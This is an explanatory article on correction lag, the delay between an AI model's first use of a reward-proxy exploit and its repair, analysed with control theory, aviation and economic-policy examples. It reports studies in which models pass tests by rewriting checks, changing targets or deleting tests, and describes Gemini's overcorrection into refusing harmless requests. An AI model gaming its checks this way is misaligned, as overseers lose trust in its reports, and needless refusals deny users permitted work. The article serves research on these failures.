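# Correction lag: the time between the discovery of an exploit and the repair of a proxy

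## Proxies, exploits and the time a repair takes

Correction lag is the time between the first use of a loophole in a measure and when a repair takes effect. The problem arises in artificial intelligence because developers can seldom measure what they want directly. They want working software, true answers or satisfied users, but they train and judge their systems on proxies, which are stand-ins a computer can measure, such as the number of passed tests or the score from a model that imitates human raters. An optimizer is anything that pushes the proxy's score up, such as a training algorithm, a deployed AI agent or a human attacker. An exploit is a way to score well on the proxy without achieving the goal. A repair is a change to the proxy, the training environment or the model that stops the exploit from raising the score or prevents its use.

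### Passing the tests without solving the problem

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. One round of this is a training step, and a run may have hundreds or thousands. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sources of reward for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and its prediction is the reward. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program, such as a set of software tests or a mathematics checker, gives the reward.

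For programming tasks, the reward usually comes from tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that developers take a past bug and its fix from a public software project, reset the project to its state before the fix, and hold back tests that fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code. Passing those tests only approximates a correct fix. A model can also pass by deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, or ending the program early with a signal of success. Training reinforces these tricks just as it would a real solution, because the reward is the same.

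*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple version of this situation. The model receives some numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, an honest answer is 3 × 7 + 5. The problem is in one file and the check is in another, and the model can edit both. It could change the target to 15 and submit 3 + 5 + 7, or rewrite the check so that it always reports success. The proxy reward is 1 if the check passes. The true reward, which the researchers did not use in training, is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem. When the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0, the model has used an exploit, which is called reward hacking when the model is trained with reinforcement learning.

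The models used both tricks. A 3-billion-parameter model hacked about 60% of problems, always by changing the target, while a 7-billion-parameter model hacked up to 96%, almost always by rewriting the check. Locking one of the two files would have stopped only one of the tricks. Khalifa and colleagues put eight models straight into reinforcement learning, and six of them improved at the real task instead of finding an exploit. Several of those six began to hack only after the researchers first trained them on about 15,600 sample solutions, about 1.2% of which used an exploit.

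Larger programming datasets have the same weakness. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) defines an exploit as a code change that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference fix. Of 873 recorded attempts in one coding model's training data, 19.4% passed their tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the bug report.

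### Goodhart's law and the over-optimization curve

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar general form in 1997, when she wrote that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The standard example is exam results, which track knowledge fairly well until the stakes are high enough for students to cheat.

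The adage gives no hint of how much pressure a measure can take. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this carefully for language models. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans. It labelled pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers then optimized a language model against the small ones while they tracked the gold score. The proxy score went on rising. The gold score rose with it, reached a peak and fell. For reinforcement learning they fitted the curve

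R(d) = d (α − β log d),

where R is the gold score and d is the distance the model has moved from its starting point (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ). The coefficient α sets the early gain and β the strength of the later decline. The peak lies where log d = α/β − 1. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their peaks came later and higher, but they still had peaks.

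The pattern also appears elsewhere. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points to the same inverted U in methods that train on preferences directly, without a reward model. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model on an incomplete test suite with three known exploits. Its pass rate on that suite rose to 0.86, while its pass rate on the complete suite peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The pattern is not universal, though. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) systematically varied small simulated environments and reward functions and found a drop in the true reward in 19.3% of their experiments.

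The proxy looks equally good on both sides of the curve's peak, so someone running a training job can't tell from it whether the peak has passed.

### The argument from continual correction

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when an incomplete proxy is never repaired. It models a world with limited resources to divide among several attributes that people value, only some of which the proxy covers. A video site, for instance, might reward its recommender for advertising revenue and engagement quality but leave out diversity and community well-being. The optimizer moves resources away from the omitted attributes. This may be worthwhile at first, but any fixed incomplete proxy leads to arbitrarily large losses if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and trading one attribute for another eventually does more harm than good.

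But people can watch for failures in a proxy and repair each one as it appears. If every repair arrives before its exploit has done much damage, the system can keep making progress even though no version of the proxy stays right for long. This is the argument from continual correction, and it has empirical support. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), hardening the environment cut the share of attempts that used an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed at about 83%.

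Gao and colleagues also worked out what repeated repair should be worth. Divide the distance d into k equal stretches and train a fresh reward model for each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

R = d (α − β log d + β log k),

which is β d log k more than a single fixed proxy would give. Each doubling of the number of reward models adds the same amount. They expected the formula to fail once the stretches became very short, and left the test of its assumptions to later work.

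Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar result under two conditions. In their model, a person replaces the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most in the current state of the world. Improvement is certain as long as the optimizer wastes no resources and does not move, within one interval, beyond the region where the current proxy is a good guide. Because the limit is on how far the optimizer moves, one that is twice as fast needs a new proxy twice as often.

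The objection to continual correction starts from that product. The optimizer keeps working during a repair, and both calculations leave out most of the time a repair takes. In one, a new reward model is ready at the start of each stretch, and in the other, the person swaps proxies instantly. Real developers have to discover a problem, understand it and build a fix while the old proxy still determines the rewards.

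A proxy may also need repair many times. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model in 72 simulated systems of rules and patched each loophole it found. Many patches closed a particular trick but left the underlying mechanism in place, and the model went on to find subtler loopholes. John Wentworth's 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* quotes a forecast by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects people to keep improving their proxies successfully for a while, until the systems become too complex for human reasoning to repair. Neither source shows that correction must fail, but each new exploit begins another correction lag.

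### The stages of a repair

The clock starts at first use, although developers usually learn the date only afterwards, from their logs.

Detection lasts until a person or a monitoring program notices something. Sometimes reading the model's attempts is enough, as when the developers described in *Maco-RL* (2026) saw models copying fixes out of a project's version history. Detection can also fail altogether. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages and gets programs that fail silently. Training an AI system against visible faults can likewise leave it with hidden ones, and then the lag has no upper limit.

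Next, someone has to confirm that the odd attempts are exploits and establish how far they reach. In the arithmetic game this takes a fraction of a second, because the true answer is quick to compute. In ordinary software, someone must compare the code's behaviour with what the task required.

The repair depends on where the fault lies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards, which need a new scoring rule, from loosely constrained environments, which need a bug fix or an explicit restriction, and acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. Hasty repairs can introduce new errors. When the auditors of code training environments had language models write new tests to close loopholes, 61.9% of those tests rejected the reference solution. Some developers do part of this work in advance. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers had an agent search for exploits until it found no more.

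The correction lag ends at rollout, when the repair goes into the running job or the deployed product. The learned behaviour takes longer to fade. Beigi and colleagues switched their coding model to the complete test suite when about 40% of its attempts were hacks, and within 20 steps the share had fallen to 6%. After 80 steps they brought the flawed tests back. Hacking then took 22 steps to reach the onset threshold, which they set at 25% of attempts in two successive checks, compared with 164 steps the first time. A developer who accidentally lets an old flaw back in therefore has much less time to notice.

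Here is a timeline for an invented training run.

| Stage | What happens | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The exploit appears on Friday night; an engineer reads a sample of attempts on Monday night | 72 |
| Confirmation | Colleagues rerun the suspicious attempts against fuller tests | 10 |
| Repair | They lock the test files and check that correct solutions still pass | 16 |
| Rollout | They load the new environment into the run | 2 |
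| **Correction lag** | | **100** |
| Fading, after the lag | The model tries the exploit less and less | 20 |

Halving the rollout time would cut the lag from 100 hours to 99. Halving the confirmation time instead would cut it to 95, and halving the detection time would cut it to 64. If a monitor cut detection to 6 hours, the lag would fall to 34 hours and repair would become the longest stage, taking up nearly half of it.

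To judge whether the lag is too long, a developer needs to know how fast the exploit spreads as well as how many hours the lag lasts. The spread rate, ρ, is the rate at which the odds of an exploit grow, where the odds are the number of attempts that use it divided by the number that do not. Suppose that each step of the invented run takes an hour and contains 1,000 attempts, that one attempt in 1,000 uses the exploit at the start, and that ρ is 0.05 per step. By hour 100, about 13% of attempts use the exploit, and the model has made roughly 2,750 exploited attempts. Halving the rollout time reduces that total only to about 2,620. Halving the detection time reduces it to about 465, because it removes the last 36 hours, when the exploit is most common.

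So the length of the lag and the spread rate have to be estimated together, and control theory has methods for calculating how much delay a loop of a given speed can tolerate. The remaining quantity is the harm per unit of exposure, which may be an attempt in training or an hour of customer use. A lag of 100 hours may be tolerable if each of the 2,750 attempts wastes a few cents of computing and slightly strengthens a bad habit, but one hour is too long if a deployed agent uses the same exploit and a single use can wipe a customer's records.

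## How much delay a feedback loop can tolerate

People who watch an AI system for exploits and repair its proxy are running a feedback loop, in which they measure an error, act to reduce it and measure again. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies such loops, explains how delay can make them fail. A late correction lets an error last longer, but enough delay can also make the corrections a source of error. If the error then grows, the loop is unstable.

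### A shower with a long pipe

Suppose water takes τ seconds to travel from the tap to the shower head. The water is too cold, so the bather turns the tap towards hot. The water stays cold for τ seconds, so the bather keeps turning. By the time the water feels right, the pipe is already full of hotter water. The bather gets scalded, turns the tap back, and overshoots in the other direction for the same reason.

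Let y(t) be the error at time t, meaning the temperature at the shower head minus the temperature the bather wants. The bather turns the tap at a speed proportional to the error, so an error of one degree changes the mix by κ degrees per second. The constant κ is the gain, which measures how strongly a controller reacts to a given error. The water arriving now left the tap τ seconds ago, so its temperature changes according to how the bather was reacting then:

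y′(t) = −κ y(t − τ),

where y′ is the rate of change of y. Without a delay, any positive gain makes the error shrink smoothly. With a delay, the loop is stable only if κτ is below π/2, or about 1.57.

That number comes from the borderline case, in which the swing neither grows nor fades. If y(t) = cos(ωt), its rate of change is −ω sin(ωt), while the delayed correction is −κ cos(ωt − ωτ). The smallest delay at which the two are equal has ωτ = π/2 and ω = κ, so κτ = π/2. The delay is then a quarter of a cycle. The bather's strongest push towards cold, a response to the hottest water, takes effect when the falling temperature is already right, and the water becomes as much too cold as it was too hot.

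With a ten-second delay in the pipe, the shower is stable only if the gain is below about 0.157 per second. At a gain of 0.03, the temperature settles without overshooting. At 0.1, it swings about every 47 seconds, but each swing is less than a quarter the size of the one before. At 0.2, each swing is nearly twice as large as the last. Stability depends only on κτ, the product of gain and delay, so a bather who reacts twice as strongly can tolerate only half the delay.

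More complicated loops can also become unstable when they respond too slowly or their gain is too high. Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, designed a controller that made a simulated system follow its target almost perfectly. When they added a slow actuator (the part that carries out the controller's commands), the same controller became unstable. In another simulation, they raised the gain without changing the actuator, and the loop became unstable above 4.59.

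### An error that grows by itself

Shower water doesn't get colder and colder because nobody touches the tap. An exploit does spread if nobody acts, because training keeps reinforcing it. The usual example in control theory is a broomstick balanced upright on a hand, which falls faster the further it leans. Adding growth at a rate ρ to the shower equation gives

y′(t) = ρ y(t) − κ y(t − τ).

Even without a delay, the gain now has to be greater than ρ, or the correction is weaker than the growth. With a delay, as Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) show in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, the loop is stable below the threshold

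τ* = arccos(ρ/κ) / √(κ² − ρ²)

and unstable above it. The borderline swing again supplies the formula. At a frequency ω, the delayed correction has to cancel the growth, which requires κ cos(ωτ) = ρ, and also account for the motion of the swing itself, which requires κ sin(ωτ) = ω. Squaring and adding the two conditions gives ω² = κ² − ρ². The first condition gives ωτ = arccos(ρ/κ), and dividing by ω gives τ*. As ρ shrinks to zero, the threshold becomes π/(2κ), the limit for the shower.

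A weaker gain tolerates more delay here too, but only up to a point. Write θ for arccos(ρ/κ), and the threshold becomes

τ* = (1/ρ) × θ/tan θ.

Since tan θ is larger than θ for every angle between 0 and π/2, the threshold is below 1/ρ for every gain, and it approaches 1/ρ as the gain falls towards ρ. No gain can therefore stabilize the loop if the delay is 1/ρ or longer. Engineers already knew that a long delay could destabilize the loop at any particular gain, but Kunisch and Rodrigues point out that the literature had not spelled out this stronger fact.

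Roughly, the limit exists because old readings understate a growing error. When the error is growing slowly, a reading that is τ old is too low by about τ times the speed of growth. The correction is therefore too weak by about κτ times that speed, and if κτ is more than 1, this shortfall alone can keep the error growing. So a weak gain has to be above ρ to overcome the growth and below about 1/τ to keep the shortfall from sustaining it. At a delay of 1/ρ, no weak gain can meet both requirements.

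In the invented training run, where the odds of the exploit grow at a rate of 0.05 per step, the limit is 1/0.05 = 20 steps. The table gives the threshold for several gains and the time each would take to halve an error with no delay.

| Gain | Longest tolerable delay (steps) | Time to halve an error without delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1ρ | 18.8 | 139 |
| 1.5ρ | 15.0 | 28 |
| 2ρ | 12.1 | 14 |
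| 5ρ | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| 10ρ | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The gain that tolerates nearly 19 steps of delay provides little control, since it would need 139 steps to halve an error even with up-to-date readings. If proxy repair behaves like this equation at all, the invented run's correction lag of 100 steps is about five times the limit, and even the 34 steps possible with a faster monitor would be too long.

### Using more than one old reading

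The 1/ρ limit applies to a controller that reacts in proportion to a single delayed reading. A more elaborate controller could also use the trend in its readings or its own past actions. Control theorists have studied a broad class of these, called linear time-invariant controllers, in which doubling the readings doubles the response and the rule relating the two doesn't change over time.

The delay margin of a controller is the longest delay it tolerates, provided it also works at every shorter delay. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, describe a theorem of Middleton and Miller, the first to show that this margin has an upper limit for linear time-invariant controllers. For a single error that grows at a rate ρ without oscillating, the limit is 2/ρ. Designers can get as close to this limit as they like in the basic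 case. In the invented run the limit would be 40 steps, which is twice the delay the simple controller tolerates but well short of 100.

A feedback loop can tolerate less delay if the system first responds to a correction by moving the wrong way, as a bicycle steered by its rear wheel does. Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, recalls that the US Department of Transportation once commissioned a safe motorcycle with rear-wheel steering, and that nobody could ride it.

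The ceiling also depends on using only linear time-invariant controllers. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2019) note in *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* that without this restriction, engineers can design a controller that tolerates delays up to any maximum they choose in advance. The exact ceiling for linear time-invariant controllers is still unknown in general.

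If the designer knows the delay, there is a simpler way out. A bather who knows that the pipe takes ten seconds, and remembers every turn of the tap in the last ten seconds, can work out what temperature is on its way and react to that instead. A controller that does this is a predictor. Let u(t) be the correction it sends at time t, so that y′(t) = ρ y(t) + u(t − τ). The error one delay ahead is then

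y(t + τ) = e^(ρτ) y(t) + ∫ e^(ρ(t − s)) u(s) ds,

where the integral runs from s = t − τ to s = t. The first term is the present error after τ more steps of growth. The second adds up the corrections that are already on their way. If the controller sends u(t) = −κ times this predicted error, then from the moment the first correction arrives the loop obeys y′ = (ρ − κ)y, as if there were no delay. Any gain above ρ will do, however long the delay.

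The 1/ρ limit does not apply to the predictor because it reacts to a forecast instead of an old reading. The 2/ρ ceiling does not apply either, because the predictor only has to work at the delay it was designed for. Middleton and Miller's theorem still implies that a linear predictor built for a delay of 100 steps in the invented run is unstable at some shorter delay. A team that sped up its repairs without adjusting the predictor could therefore make the loop worse.

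A predictor cannot prevent the error from growing during the first τ steps, before any correction arrives. An error that grows exponentially at a rate of 0.05 per step increases by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, over 100 steps.

The same factor multiplies any mistake in measuring the present error. It is 2.7 for a delay of 20 steps, 7.4 for 40 and 148 for 100. If the readings are always too high by a small amount ε and the gain is 2ρ, then with a delay of 100 steps the predictor overestimates the future error by 148ε, and its corrections hold the true error about 297ε away from zero. A wrong estimate of ρ also distorts the forecast. If the growth rate is 0.05 but is estimated at 0.055, the forecast growth over 100 steps is 245-fold instead of 148-fold.

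A predictor therefore has to keep checking its forecasts against new readings. Kunisch and Rodrigues also consider a controller that plans all its corrections at the start. This works with perfect information, but any initial mistake grows because the plan doesn't respond to it. They prove that if the controller continually updates its forecast instead, the remaining error stays proportional to the error in its estimates of the current state. They tested this on a simulated heat-like process on a square, with eight sensors and eight actuators. A delay of 0.1 time units destabilized the ordinary controller, and adding a predictor made the loop stable again. With noisy sensors, the process settled close to its target, at a distance proportional to the noise.

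### Safety margins

A loop just inside its stability limit is unreliable because it swings for a long time after every disturbance, and a small change in the system can push it over the limit. Engineers measure this weakness with the sensitivity, the ratio of a disturbance's effect with feedback to its effect without feedback. A sensitivity of 0.5 means that feedback halves the effect, and 3 means that feedback triples it. The sensitivity depends on how fast the disturbance varies.

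Åström gives e^(ρτ) as a lower limit on the peak sensitivity when an error grows at rate ρ and the delay is τ. The limit holds for every linear time-invariant controller, including predictors of that kind. With a delay of 100 steps in the invented run, feedback would amplify some disturbances at least 148-fold. The standard guarantee of stability would then cover modelling errors of at most 0.7% at the worst frequency. The predictor is stable in theory at this delay, but it would be useless in practice unless the developers had an extremely accurate model of how the exploit spreads.

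Åström's working rule is to keep ρτ below 0.33, where the lower limit on the peak is about 1.4. The rule gives sensible predictions for balancing sticks. Human nerves and muscles take about 0.07 seconds to respond, so a person should be able to balance a stick reliably only if it is longer than about half a metre. A camera system with a delay of 0.02 seconds should be able to balance one as short as about 4 centimetres. For the invented run, the rule allows a delay of up to 6.6 steps, about a third of the theoretical maximum of 20.

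Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, reaches a similar warning by another route. The article is based on a 1989 lecture in which Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, complained that his field had come to value elegant theorems over their physical consequences. His main tool was a result that Hendrik Bode had found decades earlier. If S(ω) is the sensitivity at frequency ω, then for a stable loop around a single error that grows at a rate ρ,

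∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = πρ,

where the integral covers all frequencies from zero up. The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it does harm. A better controller can move the harm from one frequency to another, but it can't change the total, and a faster-growing error makes the total larger. Stein compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who has to pile the dirt somewhere.

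Sensors, computers and actuators respond reliably only up to some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth. The designer has to fit the harm below that frequency and can't spread it thinly over an endless range of high frequencies, as theory would allow. Stein's rule of thumb for aircraft is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate of the instability. By that rule, the loop in the invented run would need to respond reliably to changes that repeat about every 13 steps.

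The X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings, fell short of the rule. It was so unstable that small pitching motions could grow at a rate of 6 per second, while Stein put its available bandwidth at 40 radians per second, less than seven times as much. Several design teams argued at length about why none of them could meet the military's standard for stability margins. Stein showed with a short calculation that the best possible peak sensitivity was about 1.75, too high to guarantee the standard. The aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement.

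Such calculations are better for spotting trouble early than for setting exact limits. Grauer, at NASA, rechecked the X-29 example in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* and agreed with the bandwidth of 40, but traced the limit to the actuators and their interaction with the control software rather than to the flexing of the airframe and the speed of the computer, as Stein had. For a newer aircraft, the X-59, an estimate based on the hardware alone was too optimistic. Grauer concluded that Stein's method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design work.

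All these rules require some estimate of ρ and τ. Van Beers and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs no model of the system. As a loop approaches instability, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so each reading resembles the previous one more closely. They cut pieces from a drone's propellers and measured this resemblance in the rotor speeds over 247 flights. With 10% blade damage, a typical value was higher than one from an undamaged flight 59% of the time, and with 15% damage, 76% of the time. The sign is useful only when compared with a record of the healthy system, and it doesn't show how close the loop is to instability.

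### When corrections have a maximum strength

The equations so far assume that a correction can be as strong as the error requires, but real corrections have a maximum strength. If a controller can reduce the error by at most U per step, it can't recover from an error larger than U/ρ, because such an error grows by more than U per step. Stein describes a loop around an unstable system as only locally stable, meaning that it returns to its target after a small disturbance but goes permanently out of control after a large enough one.

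Delay shrinks the range of errors from which the loop can recover, because the error keeps growing until the correction arrives. If no earlier corrections are on their way, the largest recoverable error is (U/ρ)e^(−ρτ), where U is the maximum strength of the correction, ρ is the error's growth rate, and τ is the delay. At a growth rate of 0.05 per step, a delay of 100 steps reduces the range to 1/148 of its size without delay. A better predictor doesn't enlarge this range, because the strength of the correction is limited.

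Suppose that a repair in the invented run can lower the odds of the exploit by at most 0.01 per step. The repair must then take effect while the odds are below 0.2, when fewer than one attempt in six uses the exploit. Starting from one attempt in 1,000, the odds pass 0.2 at about step 106. A repair with a lag of 100 steps would arrive just in time, but after a lag of 110 steps, the odds would already be rising faster than the repair could lower them.

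Stein interprets the 1986 Chernobyl accident as a failure of this sort. At low power, more steam in the reactor strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. By the time of the accident, operators had withdrawn all but six to eight of the control rods that slow the reaction, although the rules required at least 30. When the steam began to build up, the automatic controller inserted every bank of rods available to it at full speed, but this was too little and too slow, and the power rose to an estimated 100 times the reactor's rated capacity.

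Actuators also have a maximum speed, which can create delay in a loop that normally has little. If a control surface on an aircraft's wing can turn at most 50 degrees per second, reversing it by 5 degrees takes 0.1 seconds, but reversing it by 40 degrees takes 0.8 seconds, and during that time the surface is still carrying out an old command. The delay grows with the size of the command, so a loop that handles small corrections well can become unstable during large ones. In Stein's simulations of the X-29, once the surfaces were moving at full speed, a very slightly larger command made the aircraft diverge.

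This problem destroyed two early examples of the Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter that was unstable by design and depended on computers to stay in the air. The first crashed on landing in February 1989. *The Gripen*, published by the Swedish aviation museum Aeroseum, says investigators found that the pilot and the flight control system had worked against each other. Saab redesigned the control software, but a second Gripen crashed at an air show in Stockholm in August 1993. Australian Aviation's *Controls Caused Gripen Crash* reported that it was flying slowly at about 280 metres when its nose dropped and it failed to respond properly to the pilot's correction. Earlier tests had shown that extreme movements of the controls could cause a loss of control.

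The aviation news service FlightGlobal later reported that extreme stick movements could saturate the aircraft's computers, and that the aircraft responded late because its control surfaces could move only so fast. The pilot reacted to the delay with more large movements, which made the oscillation worse. Saab's next version of the software had 11 filters that limited the pilot's commands when the surfaces approached their maximum speed. This redesign worked, and by 1996 Saab had delivered 30 aircraft.

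## Where the feedback model fits proxy repair and where it does not

Proxy repair is similar enough to balancing a broomstick that the same equation can describe both. The error is the share of attempts that use an exploit, and its growth rate is the spread rate, ρ. The delay is the correction lag, and the gain is the strength of the repair, meaning how fast the share falls in response to a given reading. A repair that reacts in proportion to old readings then cannot control an exploit once the lag reaches 1/ρ, or 20 steps in the invented training run. But Kunisch and Rodrigues proved that limit for an error that can grow forever and a correction always proportional to it, and neither condition holds for most exploits.

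### How an exploit differs from a falling broomstick

An exploit stops spreading when every attempt uses it. If its odds grow at a rate ρ, its share of attempts, p, obeys

p′ = ρ p (1 − p).

While the exploit is rare, 1 − p is close to 1 and the share grows almost exactly like the error in the broomstick equation. In the invented run, the linear equation overestimates the share by only about 15% at step 100. By step 138 it gives about 100%, when the actual share is half of all attempts, and after that it gives shares above 100%. The actual share never rises by more than ρ/4 per step, which is 1.25 percentage points here.

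A bather also adjusts the tap a little at a time, whereas a developer locks the test files once, after which every attempt to edit them fails. The exploit no longer earns a reward, so training starts to make it less common. After Beigi and colleagues repaired their test suite, hacking fell from about 40% to 6% in 20 steps, which means its odds shrank at a rate of about 0.117 per step. The repair turned growth into decline, and it would have done so at any share of hacking that left some honest attempts to reinforce.

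A repair of this kind has no delay threshold beyond which it fails. The odds grow by a factor of e^(ρτ) during the lag and shrink afterwards. If the odds in the invented run shrank at the same 0.117 per step after a lag of 100 steps, they would return to their starting value in about 43 more steps. Delay still does harm, because the model uses the exploit in the meantime. The earlier limit on how large an error a loop can recover from applies to weaker measures, such as reviewers who can remove only a fixed number of exploited attempts per step.

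Sometimes a repair removes an exploit for good, leaving the feedback loop nothing to correct. Perhaps more often, the optimizer finds another exploit, as the model trained by Liu and colleagues did after many of their patches. The new exploit has its own starting share and spread rate, so measurements of the old one are a poor basis for forecasting it. This makes a predictor less reliable, because its forecast assumes a single error that grows at a known rate.

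### Runaway growth, oscillation and a steady residue

A correction loop can fail because an exploit takes over, the corrections overshoot, or new exploits appear as fast as developers remove old ones. The linear equation describes some of these failures better than others.

The feedback model predicts runaway growth when the lag is too long for a proportional repair. In training, the growth stops once nearly every attempt uses the exploit. The model also does not represent a backlog of repairs, which can grow without limit even if each repair works perfectly. Suppose a new exploit appears every 50 steps and a team that handles one at a time needs 60 steps for each. The queue then grows by one exploit every 300 steps, and each new exploit waits longer than the one before.

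Oscillation requires a quantity that can be wrong in both directions. The share of exploited attempts can only be too high, since it can't fall below zero, but a grader can be too strict or too lenient, and a penalty on long answers can be too strong or too weak. Suppose developers find that answers are too long and raise the penalty. The next batch of samples comes from before the change, so the answers still look too long, and the developers raise the penalty again. By the time the samples reflect both increases, the answers are too short. The linear theory fits this case well, as it does the shower with the long pipe.

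Google documented an over-correction in its Gemini chatbot in February 2024. Image generators had often drawn stereotypes, so Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Gemini did this even where a range made no sense, and drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, and Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible, explained that the model had also become much more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. The repair seems to have been too broad rather than too late, so the case is evidence of overshoot but not of the repeated swings that delay produces. The automatically written tests that rejected correct reference solutions for code were too broad in the same way.

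A steady residue appears when new exploits keep arriving. The linear equation can represent this if a constant inflow, d, is added to the error at every step. As long as the loop is stable, the error settles at

y = d/(κ − ρ),

where κ is the gain. The delay does not appear in this formula, which makes it a bad guide to proxy repair, where each new exploit spreads freely for a whole correction lag before anything acts on it. Suppose that a new exploit appears in the invented run every 50 steps, always starting at one attempt in 1,000. With a lag of 100 steps, each accounts for about 2,750 exploited attempts before its repair, an average of 55 per step, or 5.5% of all attempts. With a lag of 34 steps, each accounts for only about 89, and the average falls below 0.2%. (Both figures leave out the attempts made while the learned behaviour fades.) Cutting the lag to about a third cuts the residue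 roughly thirtyfold.

### Late corrections in economic policy

Governments that try to steady an economy face a similar problem, because a change in spending or interest rates takes effect months after the events that prompted it. In the 1950s A. W. Phillips, an engineer turned economist, modelled such policies as feedback controllers. He found that a policy proportional to the current shortfall in output reduces a lasting shortfall but doesn't remove it. A policy that responds to the sum of past shortfalls can remove the rest, but it tends to cause cycles when there are lags. Responding to the trend as well helps damp the cycles.

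The bather follows a rule that is prone to cycles, because he keeps turning the tap for as long as the water feels wrong. Developers who tighten a penalty a little after every complaint follow the same kind of rule. If they instead set the penalty according to the current number of complaints, they are less likely to overshoot, but some error will probably remain.

Milton Friedman showed that a late policy can do harm without making the economy unstable. Friedman (1966), in *The effects of a full-employment policy on economic stability*, an essay that dates from the early 1950s, treated the policy as one fluctuation added to another. Let X be the fluctuations that would occur without the policy and Y the effect of the policy. If their standard deviations are σX and σY and their correlation is r, the variance of the sum is

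σX² + σY² + 2r σX σY.

This is smaller than σX², the variance without the policy, only if

r < −σY/(2σX).

A policy half as large as the fluctuations therefore reduces variance only if its correlation with them is below −0.25, and one of equal size needs a correlation below −0.5. A policy twice as large can't help, because no correlation is below −1. If the policy is uncorrelated with the fluctuations, it adds its own variance. For a given negative correlation r, the best size is −r times that of the fluctuations, which leaves 1 − r² of the original variance, so a correlation of −0.5 removes at most a quarter of it.

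Delay weakens the correlation. Suppose that X is a regular cycle and Y is its exact opposite, but delayed. A policy as large as the cycle then does harm if it is more than a sixth of a cycle late. A smaller policy can still help if the delay is less than a quarter of a cycle, the point at which the correlation reaches zero. With a delay between a quarter and three-quarters of a cycle, a policy of any size makes the fluctuations worse.

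The Nobel committee cited Friedman's demonstration of how complex stabilization policy is, and Forder and Monnery's *Why did Milton Friedman win the Nobel Prize?* argues that this formal analysis was his most important contribution to the subject. The analysis requires no theory of how an economy works, so it applies equally to a length penalty or a grader's strictness. But once a policy is in force, nobody can directly observe X, the outcome without the policy. Developers who change a penalty see only the combined result, and need a comparison run without the change to tell whether it helped.

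Friedman and others concluded that governments should avoid fine-tuning and let the money supply grow at a constant rate. Cooper and Fischer (1972), in *Stabilization Policy and Lags*, tested that advice in a simple model where a fraction β of each period's deviation in output carries over to the next and a random shock is added. If β is 0.5 and policy does nothing, the variance of output is a third larger than the variance of the shocks. A policy that responds to both the level of output and its latest change can remove all of that excess, however long the lags are, but it must be stronger when the lags are longer. In one case, for each unit that output is too high, the policy pushes five units in the other direction and takes back four of them in the next period.

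Unpredictable lags are a better argument for caution. When Cooper and Fischer let β vary at random, which also varied the timing of the policy's effects, the best policy responded less strongly to changes in output. They mapped the possible policies for one such case. The economy is stable across a large region of the map, but policy does better than doing nothing only in a smaller region inside it. Policies in the rest of the large region keep the economy stable but do worse than doing nothing, as Friedman's condition allows.

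The optimism about long lags doesn't carry over to exploits. In the feedback model, part of a policy's effect arrives in the period when the government sets it, so a large enough policy can have a substantial effect early. During a correction lag, the repair has no effect. The modelled economy also drifts back towards its target without help, so a weak correction always helps when β is positive. An exploit grows instead, and a correction weaker than that growth only slows it down. The warning about variable lags carries over better, since a team that can't tell whether a repair will take one day or five can't forecast how much correction the trained model will need when the repair arrives.

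### Guarantees for correction while the system runs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell avoid the need for a forecast by limiting how far the optimizer can move before a person replaces the proxy. The person chooses the new proxy's attributes by their sensitivity, which is how much value increases when an attribute gets slightly more of the limited resources.

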